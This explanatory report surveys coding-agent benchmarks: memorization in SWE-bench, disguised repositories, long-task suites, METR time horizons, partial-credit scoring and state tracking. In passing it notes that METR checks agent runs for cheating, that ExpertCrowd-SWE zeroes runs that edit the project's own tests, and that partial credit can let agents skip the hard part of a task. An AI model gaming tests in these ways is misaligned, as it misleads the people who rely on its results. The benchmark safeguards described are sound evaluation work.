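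A task written from scratch has no earlier public fix that a model could have seen in training. ExpertCrowd-SWE uses such tasks and keeps 76 of its 100 private. Pigott also describes checking the tasks for similarity to 93 public datasets. Private tasks stay unfamiliar to models longer than published ones, but outside researchers can't examine their tests for the faults that audits found in SWE-bench.

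Developers can also screen for memorization after a test. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic looked for signs of it in three SWE-bench versions and left the flagged problems out of the main scores for Claude Opus 4.7. *SWE Atlas* also compares agents' patches with the reference patches and reports too little overlap for word-for-word recall. This comparison can miss a model that remembers how a fix works but writes it differently.

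Licensed company code avoids the problem of public fixes and keeps the tasks realistic. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tests on private code that the vendor licensed from companies. One task is to fix a billing service that issues invoices without tax, on a platform where businesses handle tax in different ways. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%. Each model attempted each of ten tasks eight times, so the gap is four runs out of 80.

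Repeating a task doesn't make the sample of tasks larger. If Fable 5.1 always solved some tasks and always failed the others, the standard error of its score would be about 15 percentage points. The result is therefore a rough indication of performance on private code, and it comes from a company with a commercial interest in the subject.

### Why a lower score doesn't prove contamination

Fable 5.1 solved 99.1% of the repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 38.8% on Real-SWE. Memory probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The Real-SWE tasks have shorter instructions, involve several connected services and depend on one company's rules, so they would probably be harder even for a model that had seen neither set.

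In 2025, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and 15.7% of the commercial ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code. Contamination of the public set would also produce a gap, and these scores can't separate the two explanations.

Separating them requires a comparison in which exposure to the answers changes but difficulty doesn't. One option is to use two models of similar ability, one trained before the old tasks became public and one trained after that but before the new tasks. If the new tasks are simply harder, both models should lose about the same amount. The effect of exposure would be roughly

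(B's score on old tasks − B's score on new tasks) − (A's score on old tasks − A's score on new tasks),

where A is the model trained earlier and B the one trained later. For example, if A falls from 50% to 40% and B from 55% to 35%, the new tasks cost A 10 points and B 20, so exposure may account for the other 10.

This comparison is hardly possible for SWE-bench Verified. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) note in *BenchChecker* that most of its fixes date from before 2023, while the training data of nearly all leading models runs to 2024 or later. Every capable model has had a chance to see those fixes, so researchers have looked for indirect comparisons.

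### Naming the file without seeing the code

One approach is to give a model the text of an issue and ask which file needs changing, without access to the repository. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, did this with ten models. They compared SWE-bench Verified with other SWE-bench tasks, with more recent issues from the same projects, and with issues from seven other popular Python projects. OpenAI's o3 did best on Verified:

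| Source of the issues | Correct file, all issues | Correct file, issues with no path or import statement |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| More recent issues, same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

These figures are from the paper's charts, and its text gives somewhat different ranges for the last two rows. The comparison with more recent issues is the most useful, because general knowledge of a project should help with both old and new issues. The 17-point gap is consistent with memorization of particular tasks. But OpenAI's reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which should also make the right file easier to name.

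Liang and colleagues also removed entire functions from files and asked models to rewrite them. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that matched the human version. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the other projects.

A second study suggests that part of the advantage comes from knowing file names. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) compares Verified with issues from January 2025 in SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new tasks. Given only the issue text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one of the edited files for 73% of the Verified tasks and 35% of the newer ones. When it was also given a list of the project's files, it did so for 84% of the Verified tasks and 87% of the newer ones.

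The list removed the whole difference, which it wouldn't have done if the model had mainly been remembering individual fixes. But results on the other comparison sets were mixed. With the list, the model reached 74% on SWE-rebench issues from September 2025 and 69% on a set called BeetleBox, still below its score on Verified.

Prathifkumar and colleagues place more weight on how often the model named every file the fix changed. Given only the issue text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 65% of the Verified tasks and 12% of the BeetleBox tasks. This comparison depends heavily on how many files each fix changes, because a model that correctly names only one file gets full credit for a one-file fix and none for a three-file fix.

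### Changing the code's appearance

Neither study measures how much memory adds to a resolve rate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, come closer by keeping the task the same but changing how the repository looks. They reword the issue, rename the project's files and functions, reorder definitions and rewrite some of the code near the bug without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Their software translates the agent's work back to the original names before the usual tests run.

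| Model | Original repository | Disguised repository |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini scores cover only 300 tasks, which the researchers picked because they showed the strongest signs of leakage. For the three models that attempted the full set, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by 0 to 2.0 points. More than 80% of the additional actions in the two models analysed went into exploring the repository. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and still submitted the same patch.

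The disguise might simply make tasks harder, since misleading names would slow down a human programmer too. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This only weakly supports their explanation, because a loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been four or five tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small.

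### Sorting tasks by likely exposure

Wu, He and colleagues estimate which tasks a model has probably seen, without changing the tasks. Their software first checks whether the model can complete distinctive fragments of a project's code, as evidence that the project was in its training data. It then checks whether the human fix was still in the project when the model's training data ended. If maintainers had replaced the fix by then, the task counts as probably unseen.

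The ten best SWE-bench Verified entries as of October 2025 scored 5.2% to 11.8% lower, in relative terms, on the probably unseen tasks. The leading entry, an agent called TRAE, solved 394 of the 500 tasks (78.8%) and 130 of the 174 probably unseen ones (74.7%).

However, the unseen group has a larger share of hard tasks. Fixes estimated to take over an hour make up 15% of this group, compared with 9% of the full set. If TRAE had kept its original success rate in each difficulty band, it would have scored 76.3% on the unseen tasks. The mix of difficulties therefore explains about 2.5 of the 4.1 points it lost. The remaining 1.6 points, or about three tasks, could come from memory or chance.

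Wu, He and colleagues find the largest effect among tasks of one to four hours, where all ten entries lost at least 20%. That band has at most 25 unseen tasks, so a loss of this size amounts to only one to three tasks per entry. The method can also miss exposure, because a model may have trained on an older copy of the project that still contained the fix.

The estimated relative loss on unseen tasks fell from 42.5% for a model from 2023 to 5.2% by 2025. Wu, He and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models are better at solving unfamiliar problems. Their data end in October 2025, before any model scored above 90% on SWE-bench Verified.

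## What makes a coding task long, and how well do agents do now?

The fix for Django's username check changes two lines. OpenAI's reviewers thought few of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take a developer more than an hour, and Deng and colleagues built SWE-bench Pro partly because so many of the older tasks need only a line or two of code. Since 2025, researchers have published several benchmarks with tasks meant to take a skilled person hours, days or longer. These benchmarks measure length in different ways, so a task that is long by one measure can be short by another.

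### Four measures of length

The size of the human solution is the easiest measure of a coding task's length to count. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical solution is about 33 lines for SWE-bench Verified, 107 for SWE-bench Pro and 3,700 for its own benchmark. But a program may have generated some of those lines. RoadmapBench's five tasks from Fyne, a toolkit for building user interfaces, have a median solution of 20,339 lines in 876 files, while its six tasks from thread-pool, a C++ library, have a median of 1,065 lines in two files. A Fyne task isn't necessarily 19 times as much work. Size still matters within the benchmark, where Claude's success rate falls from 48% on the tasks that change the fewest files to 19% on those that change the most.

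Human working time is closer to what people usually mean by a long task. But it is expensive to collect and depends on who does the work, since someone who knows a codebase is much faster than a newcomer. Many benchmarks therefore rely on estimates. Deng and colleagues, for instance, say their tasks may take a professional hours to days.

The number of steps, or turns, an agent takes depends heavily on the harness. On RoadmapBench, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 140 turns per task in the OpenHands harness and 59 in Terminus 2, which lets a model send several commands in one turn. It resolved almost the same share of tasks in both, 39.1% and 38.3%.

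Running time depends on the speed of the model and on how long the project's own tests take. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded steps and time for seven models on the 100 tasks of ExpertCrowd-SWE in October 2026:

| Model | Score | Median steps | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 160 | 80 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 33 | 36 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 127 | 56 minutes |
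| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 166 | 40 minutes |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 137 | 100 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 160 | 51 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 73 | 69 minutes |

The tasks are the same in every row, but the step counts differ by a factor of five. Gemini 3.8 Flash took the most steps but finished in less than half the time Qwen 3.8 Max took. For any one model, runs with more steps succeeded about as often as runs with fewer. Step count and running time therefore mostly reflect how an agent works and are poor measures of how much work a task needs.

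Lines changed and agent steps can also rank two benchmarks differently. The median solution in ExpertCrowd-SWE changes 471 lines, about an eighth of RoadmapBench's median. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 took slightly more steps on ExpertCrowd-SWE than Claude Opus 4.7 took on RoadmapBench, though the comparison is rough because the models and harnesses differed.

None of the four measures shows whether the parts of a task depend on each other, which METR treats as essential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. By this standard, a benchmark that asks for all the changes in a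 new software release may be shorter than its line count suggests, since some of the changes could be made separately.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and summarises each model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing. In the first paper on the method, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

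METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then runs an agent six times on each task, looks for cheating, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

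p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the predicted chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve often used for probabilities, when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of t. At t = h the fraction is 1/2.

For example, suppose an agent attempts ten tasks of each of seven lengths:

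| Human time | Tasks solved out of 10 | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 8 | 81% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 68% |
| 2 hours | 5 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 32% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 19% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 10% |

The best-fitting curve has h = 2 hours and k of about 1.06, so the odds of success roughly halve each time the task length doubles. The agent's 50% horizon is two hours, and its 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is about 32 minutes.

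METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

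The curve has only one slope parameter, so results on long tasks affect the estimate for short ones. Suppose a new version of the agent solves two more of the 8-hour tasks and three more of the 16-hour tasks, and its results on all other tasks, including the short ones, stay the same. Its 50% horizon rises to about 3.4 hours, but its 80% horizon falls from 32 minutes to 23. METR (2026) acknowledges this weakness in a note on the method's limits and suggests a more flexible curve.

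In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a curve of that kind to results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Doublings of the horizon are not equal steps in ability, and the early ones may have required little improvement.

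### The latest horizons and the longest tasks

In early 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the times humans need for them are more often guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

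A strong agent solves nearly everything in the suite, so the point where its success falls to 50% may lie past the longest task, and METR then has to extend the curve to find it. When METR (2026) introduced an enlarged set of tasks in January, it already said that relatively few were beyond the latest models. Suppose an agent solves nine out of ten 8-hour tasks and seven out of ten 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 25 hours. If the agent solves one more 16-hour task, that point moves to about 52 hours. A real estimate also uses shorter tasks, which make it more stable, but it still needs long tasks that the agent fails.

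Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for them. If all the human times were too high or too low by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon would become about 5 or 28 hours. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, unless METR's testers were systematically better on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

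METR published a further update in November 2026. According to its title, capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

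A long horizon on METR's suite also doesn't translate directly to everyday work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. Horizons also vary widely between fields. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He calculates that, at 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for comparable models. His ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google.

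The gap is probably real, since OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks. Its size is much less certain, because Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models and estimated their horizons from a general index of benchmark scores.

### Six benchmarks with longer tasks

The table lists the main benchmarks of long coding tasks, with their sizes and the most recent scores from the sources discussed here. The figures for SWE-EVO are averages, and those for RoadmapBench and ExpertCrowd-SWE are medians.

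| Benchmark | Tasks | Size | Scoring | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | about 107 lines | every required test must pass | 23.3% in September 2025, 80.3% eight months later (public tasks) |
| SWE-EVO | 48 | about 611 lines, 21 files | 874 tests per task | 21% (GPT-5, 2025) |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 91 repositories | pass or fail | 72.3% (October 2026) |
| RoadmapBench | 115 | 3,700 lines, 51 files | pass or fail, plus a score for completed parts | 39.1% resolved, 69.2% completed (Claude Opus 4.7, 2026) |
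| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 | 471 lines, 4.5 files | partial credit | 67.3% (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 | up to 20 hours of running time | 0 to 100% per run | – |

Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose fastest. GPT-5 had the best score when the benchmark launched, 23.3%, but it later scored 41.8% on the public tasks. If both figures are for the same version of GPT-5, about 18 of the 57 points gained in eight months could have come from different test conditions. Claude Opus 5 has since solved nearly every task in the repaired version, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best models.

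In both SWE-EVO and RoadmapBench, an agent has to turn one release of a program into the next. Pham, Le and colleagues (2025) based the SWE-EVO tasks on the release notes of seven Python projects. GPT-5 solved 21% of these tasks with OpenHands, compared with 65% of SWE-bench Verified. Xu and colleagues, who have a rival benchmark, object that nobody systematically checked whether the release notes mention everything the tests require. Part of the gap may therefore come from unfair tests like those that audits found in SWE-bench.

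For RoadmapBench, Xu and colleagues rewrote the notes as a list of goals, with function names, default values and expected errors. The benchmark covers 17 projects in five programming languages. Each task has 3 to 12 parts, each with its own tests. The researchers also had agents of different abilities attempt every task, traced their failures and fixed any task whose instructions had caused them.

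Within these tasks, agents completed on average 64% of the parts that fix a bug but only 36% of the parts that create a new component. SWE-bench consists largely of bug fixes, which helps explain how a model can score above 80% there and below 40% on this benchmark. In 58% of the parts that Claude Opus 4.6 failed, its code compiled but behaved incorrectly. Weaker models often wrote code that wouldn't build or left out features. For Seed-2.0-Pro, these problems made up 41% and 31% of failures, respectively. An AI model sorted the failures, so the percentages are approximate.

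Giving an agent more time doesn't necessarily help. Most models on RoadmapBench gained little after their first 200 steps, though Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving. It scored highest of the 13 models tested, at 39.1%, but Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so that score probably understates what agents can do now.

DeepSWE and ExpertCrowd-SWE both use tasks written from scratch. According to Epoch AI, every model tested on DeepSWE runs in mini-SWE-agent, attempts each task four times and gets credit only for attempts that pass. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, 17 engineers each wrote requests for a codebase they knew. The requests are short, with a median of 148 words, and describe what to change but not how.

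In early October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE, but their scores on ExpertCrowd-SWE span 34.8 points. Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest partial credit as one reason for the wider gap, but it can't be the main one, because Claude Opus 5.5 would still lead DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 26.6% to 3.0% if only perfect solutions counted. The tasks are a more likely cause. The researchers selected the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current leading models, so the scores are a poor guide to how often agents succeed at ordinary requests.

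The treatment of unfinished runs also affects the ranking. DeepSWE counts a timeout as a failure, whereas ExpertCrowd-SWE discards a run that reaches the limit on steps or output and tries again, which is a questionable choice for a benchmark of long tasks. It discarded 27 runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. If those 27 runs had each scored zero instead of a typical score, Claude Opus 5.5 would have lost about 3.6 points, which is its entire lead. The lead was not statistically significant anyway.

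FrontierSWE v2, from September 2026, gives agents by far the most time, up to 20 hours for each attempt. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page describes 34 tasks that include rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig, decoding speech from recordings of brain activity and training a model to forecast the weather. One group of tasks tests visual reasoning. Agents attempt each task five times. The leaderboard's main figure is the mean score, and it also shows the best and worst of the five. With only 34 tasks, going from 0 to 100% on one task raises the overall score by almost three points.

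### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, and under SWE-bench's original scoring rule, a single mistake reduces the task's score to zero. For example, if ten tasks have five equal parts each, an agent that completes four parts of every task does 80% of the work but resolves none of the tasks. It scores lower than an agent that finishes five tasks and makes no progress on the others, though it would score higher if partial work counted, because the second agent does only 50% of the work.

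RoadmapBench reports both figures. Its completion score gives each part a weight for its complexity and adds up the weights of the parts that pass:

| Model | Tasks resolved | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.1% | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.2% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.6% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.9% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.3% | 48.6% |

GPT-5.4 resolved only three fewer tasks than Claude Opus 4.6, but its completion score is 13 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved more tasks than DeepSeek V4 Pro but has a lower completion score, because DeepSeek V4 Pro got further with the tasks it didn't finish.

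If Claude Opus 4.7 had a 69.2% chance of completing each part and the parts were independent, it would finish a five-part task 0.692⁵, or about 16%, of the time. It actually resolved 39.1% of tasks, so its failures cluster, with several in some tasks and none in others. Some tasks are harder throughout, and one early mistake can ruin the parts that depend on it, but the resolve rate alone can't show how much each contributes.

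Partial credit lets an agent collect points for the easy parts of a task and skip the part that matters. ExpertCrowd-SWE limits this with two kinds of rule, called blockers and gates. Failing a blocker caps the score at a fixed level, whereas in FrontierCode it means a zero. If the cap is 60%, a solution that meets 85% of the weighted criteria but fails a blocker gets 60%. A solution that fails a gate, such as a rule against editing the project's own tests, gets zero.

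These rules lowered or capped the scores of about one run in ten. They reduced Claude Opus 5.5's score the most, by 3.7 points, because it had more credit to lose, but they didn't change the ranking. They can still determine which model does better on a single task. On one about cancelling jobs in a Go program called Asynq, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

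Even the best models produce a complete solution to these tasks in only about a quarter of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 of the 100 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra did so in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who can run an agent several times and check the results would therefore do better with Claude Opus 5.5, while someone who needs the first attempt to be right may prefer GPT-6 Astra.

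## Do long coding tasks measure state tracking?

Long coding tasks require state tracking, but they also require other skills, and an agent can look up much of the state instead of remembering it. Simpler tests, in which models only have to follow a series of changes, show how well they track state when they can't look it up.

### What an agent has to keep track of

An agent that works on a codebase for hours needs to know which files it has changed, how each part of the program now depends on the others, which explanations for a bug it has ruled out, and which requirements it still has to meet.

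For example, suppose a coffee roaster records its batches in a database. A server passes the data to other programs through an interface, and staff view and enter batches on a web page, the client. The owner makes three requests, one after the other:

| Request | Database | Interface | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | `weight_kg` | `weight_kg` | `weight_kg` |
| 1. Rename the field | `batch_weight_kg` | `batch_weight_kg` | `batch_weight_kg` |
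| 2. Add a report of the total weight | no change | the report adds up `batch_weight_kg` | shows the total |
| 3. Store grams, but keep showing kilograms | `batch_weight_g` | `batch_weight_kg`, after dividing by 1,000 | no change |

If the agent overlooks the client in request 1, the web page keeps sending `weight_kg`, and the server rejects every new batch because the weight is missing. Request 3 is harder because the report from request 2 now has to convert grams to kilograms, but request 3 doesn't mention the report. If the agent changes only the column name in the report's code, the report shows 20 kilograms of coffee as 20,000.

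### Tests of state tracking alone

Researchers also test state tracking with tasks that need no software engineering. One is to predict the values of a program's variables after each line:

| Line | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `a, b = b, a` | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| `b, c = c, b` | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| `a, c = c, a` | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each line swaps two variables. The order matters, because doing the second swap before the first would make the final values 2, 1 and 3. A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of items, so working out the combined effect of these lines means composing permutations. *Debugging code world models* (2026) uses a longer version with five variables to test models that predict a program's state as it runs.

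In another test, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, gave models the contents of seven boxes and up to 12 operations, such as moving a map from one box to another, and asked what each box held at the end. They separately scored the boxes that no operation had touched, because a model can get those right by copying the initial description. Llama 7B, an early open model, was right on 98% of the untouched boxes and 4% of the others.

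In that study, Kim and colleagues mainly asked whether training on code improves this ability, comparing models with versions trained further on code. The code versions of DeepSeek 7B and of the 13B and 70B Llama 2 models did consistently better on boxes whose contents had changed, while the smallest Llama 2 model and Gemma 8B gained little. Extra training on mathematics did not consistently help, though some of the mathematics datasets were far smaller than the code ones. The best model, a 70B Code Llama, was right on 64.9% of the changed boxes.

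StateBench, a newer benchmark, divides state tracking into four levels. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, explain them through variables in a program:

| Level | Example | What the final value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | `let x = 4`, never changed | the only assignment |
| aperiodic | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | the latest assignment |
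| soluble | `x = x + 5` | every change since the last reset |
| general | `x, y = y, x` | every change, in the right order |

At the second level, a model that misses an early change can still answer correctly if a later assignment replaces the value, but at the general level, one missed swap usually makes the final answer wrong. Real code contains both kinds of problem. For a set of short Python functions, Petty and colleagues counted the steps at which altering a variable could change the output. Many functions had very few such steps, and many others had a large number.

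*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) points out that permutation tests use a fixed set of slots and exact updates, so they miss some properties of state tracking in conversation and code. A programmer, by contrast, also creates and deletes the things they have to track.

### What transformers can track

Most leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers, so a longer input doesn't give the model more layers for working out a chain of changes. Theorists have proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision can't compose permutations of five items at every input length in a single pass, unless two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are equal, which most theorists don't expect. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because each new token adds computation. The theorem concerns unlimited lengths,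 so it can't explain a failure on any particular input.

Models learn partial ways around the limit. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes two procedures that models learn for composing permutations. In one, successive layers combine short stretches of the sequence into longer ones. In the other, the model first determines whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which takes only a few layers, and then computes the rest of the answer.

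Language models can fail to compose even two permutations when they can't write out the steps. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) found that Qwen3.8-27B composed two permutations of five items correctly in 3 of 100 cases when it had to answer at once, and in 96 of 100 when it could write out its reasoning. With written reasoning, it made no errors on sequences of 8 to 32 permutations, but at 256 it got every step right in only one of four attempts.

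The strongest models can track much longer sequences. In Lee's longest test, a model reads a list of 1,000 room swaps among five people and has to work out where everyone ends up. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents of this length by reasoning alone. Two other models solved four of the five documents, one model solved one, and four models solved none. Sonnet 5.5 typically used about 28,000 tokens of reasoning per document.

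StateBench results look worse. Petty and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The models did well on the two easier levels but fell to chance on the two harder ones as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Lee ran some of the same tasks and found that limits on output length caused part of the failure. On 30 soluble tasks of 32,000 tokens, Opus 5.5 was right on all 17 that it finished and reached the output limit on the other 13.

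GPT-6 Sol solved none of 30 general tasks, though it ran out of output space on only four. When Lee quadrupled the limit and raised the reasoning effort, it solved only one, so output limits don't explain its results. Training on code may well have the benefit that Kim and colleagues found in 2024, but it has not been enough to make state tracking reliable.

### Memory outside the model

A coding agent rarely has to work like this. The repository contains the current names, the version history records what has changed, notes can list the remaining requirements, and tests reveal some of the inconsistencies. After request 1 in the coffee example, the agent can search every file for `weight_kg` to find each remaining use of the old name, without remembering any of them. An agent may therefore pass by searching well, without keeping an accurate account of the program.

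Lee's experiments strengthen this objection. GPT-6 Sol solved none of the 30 general StateBench tasks without running code, but solved 27 when it could. It solved all 30 when it only had to list each change and a separate program combined them. On the 1,000 room swaps, all seven models tested both ways scored five out of five with the same division of labour, including four that had solved none alone. Lee works for a company developing this kind of add-on, but the principle doesn't depend on its product. A simple text search and a short program also solved every room-swap document, taking less than a millisecond on the longest ones.

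The reply is that software work is supposed to use external memory, since human programmers also search files and keep notes. Using this memory well also takes skill, because the agent has to realise that something may have changed, look in the right place and recognise which record is current. In request 3, searching for the old column name leads to the report, but the agent still has to notice that the numbers are now in grams.

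Agents don't always use the information available to them. In the StaminaBench tests described below, a file of instructions stayed in the agent's working directory throughout, and agents kept breaking its rules. Passing a long task is good evidence that a model and its tools can keep a codebase consistent, but weak evidence that the model could track the same changes without the tools.

### How errors add up

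Suppose a task has n steps that all have to be right, each succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and the agent never corrects one. The chance of finishing the task is then pⁿ. With 100 steps at 99% reliability, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The number of steps an agent can complete with a success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If each step succeeds independently with 99% probability, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, ten times as many. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that small gains on short tests can conceal large gains on long tasks.

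Test feedback changes the calculation. If tests expose some errors and the agent repairs a share c of all its errors before the next step, the error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). For an agent with 99% reliability:

| Share of errors repaired | Reliability after repair | Success over 100 steps | Steps at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 50% | 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
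| 80% | 99.8% | 82% | 346 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

If the tests run after every step, repairing nine out of ten errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many. If they run only at the end, the agent may already have built a lot of code on a mistake.

Real agents don't match the assumptions exactly. The same 2025 paper found that models' reliability changes during a long task and that models sometimes correct themselves. The effect of an error also depends on the task. In one of Lee's runs, the system misread the 278th of 43,687 permutations, and the state it reported was wrong at every later position. In software, a later request may delete the faulty feature and the error with it.

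### One hundred rounds of changes

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this kind of reliability directly. An agent first builds a small web server from a specification, then receives 100 rounds of change requests. Each round combines several changes, such as adding a field, deleting a type of record or adding a report. The request to rename `weight_kg` in the coffee example comes from the benchmark's published requests. The code can grow to about 6,000 lines.

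The benchmark's software keeps a correct description of what the server should do, updates it with every request to the agent, and generates a new set of tests from it without using an AI model. The tests send requests to the running server and check the replies, so the agent can organise the code in any way. A run ends at the first round in which the server still fails a test after the permitted retries. The score is the average number of rounds passed over 20 runs, counting the initial build as a round.

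With no retries, the best combination of model and harness passed 6.2 rounds on average. With two retries per round and detailed error messages, the best passed 57.0. The open-weight model GLM-5 achieved both results, but in different harnesses. In the OpenCode harness, GLM-5 passed 4.5 rounds without retries, 10.7 when it could retry but was told only that something had failed, and 57.0 when it could retry with detailed error messages. Most of the gain therefore came from the details in the error messages, not from the extra attempts.

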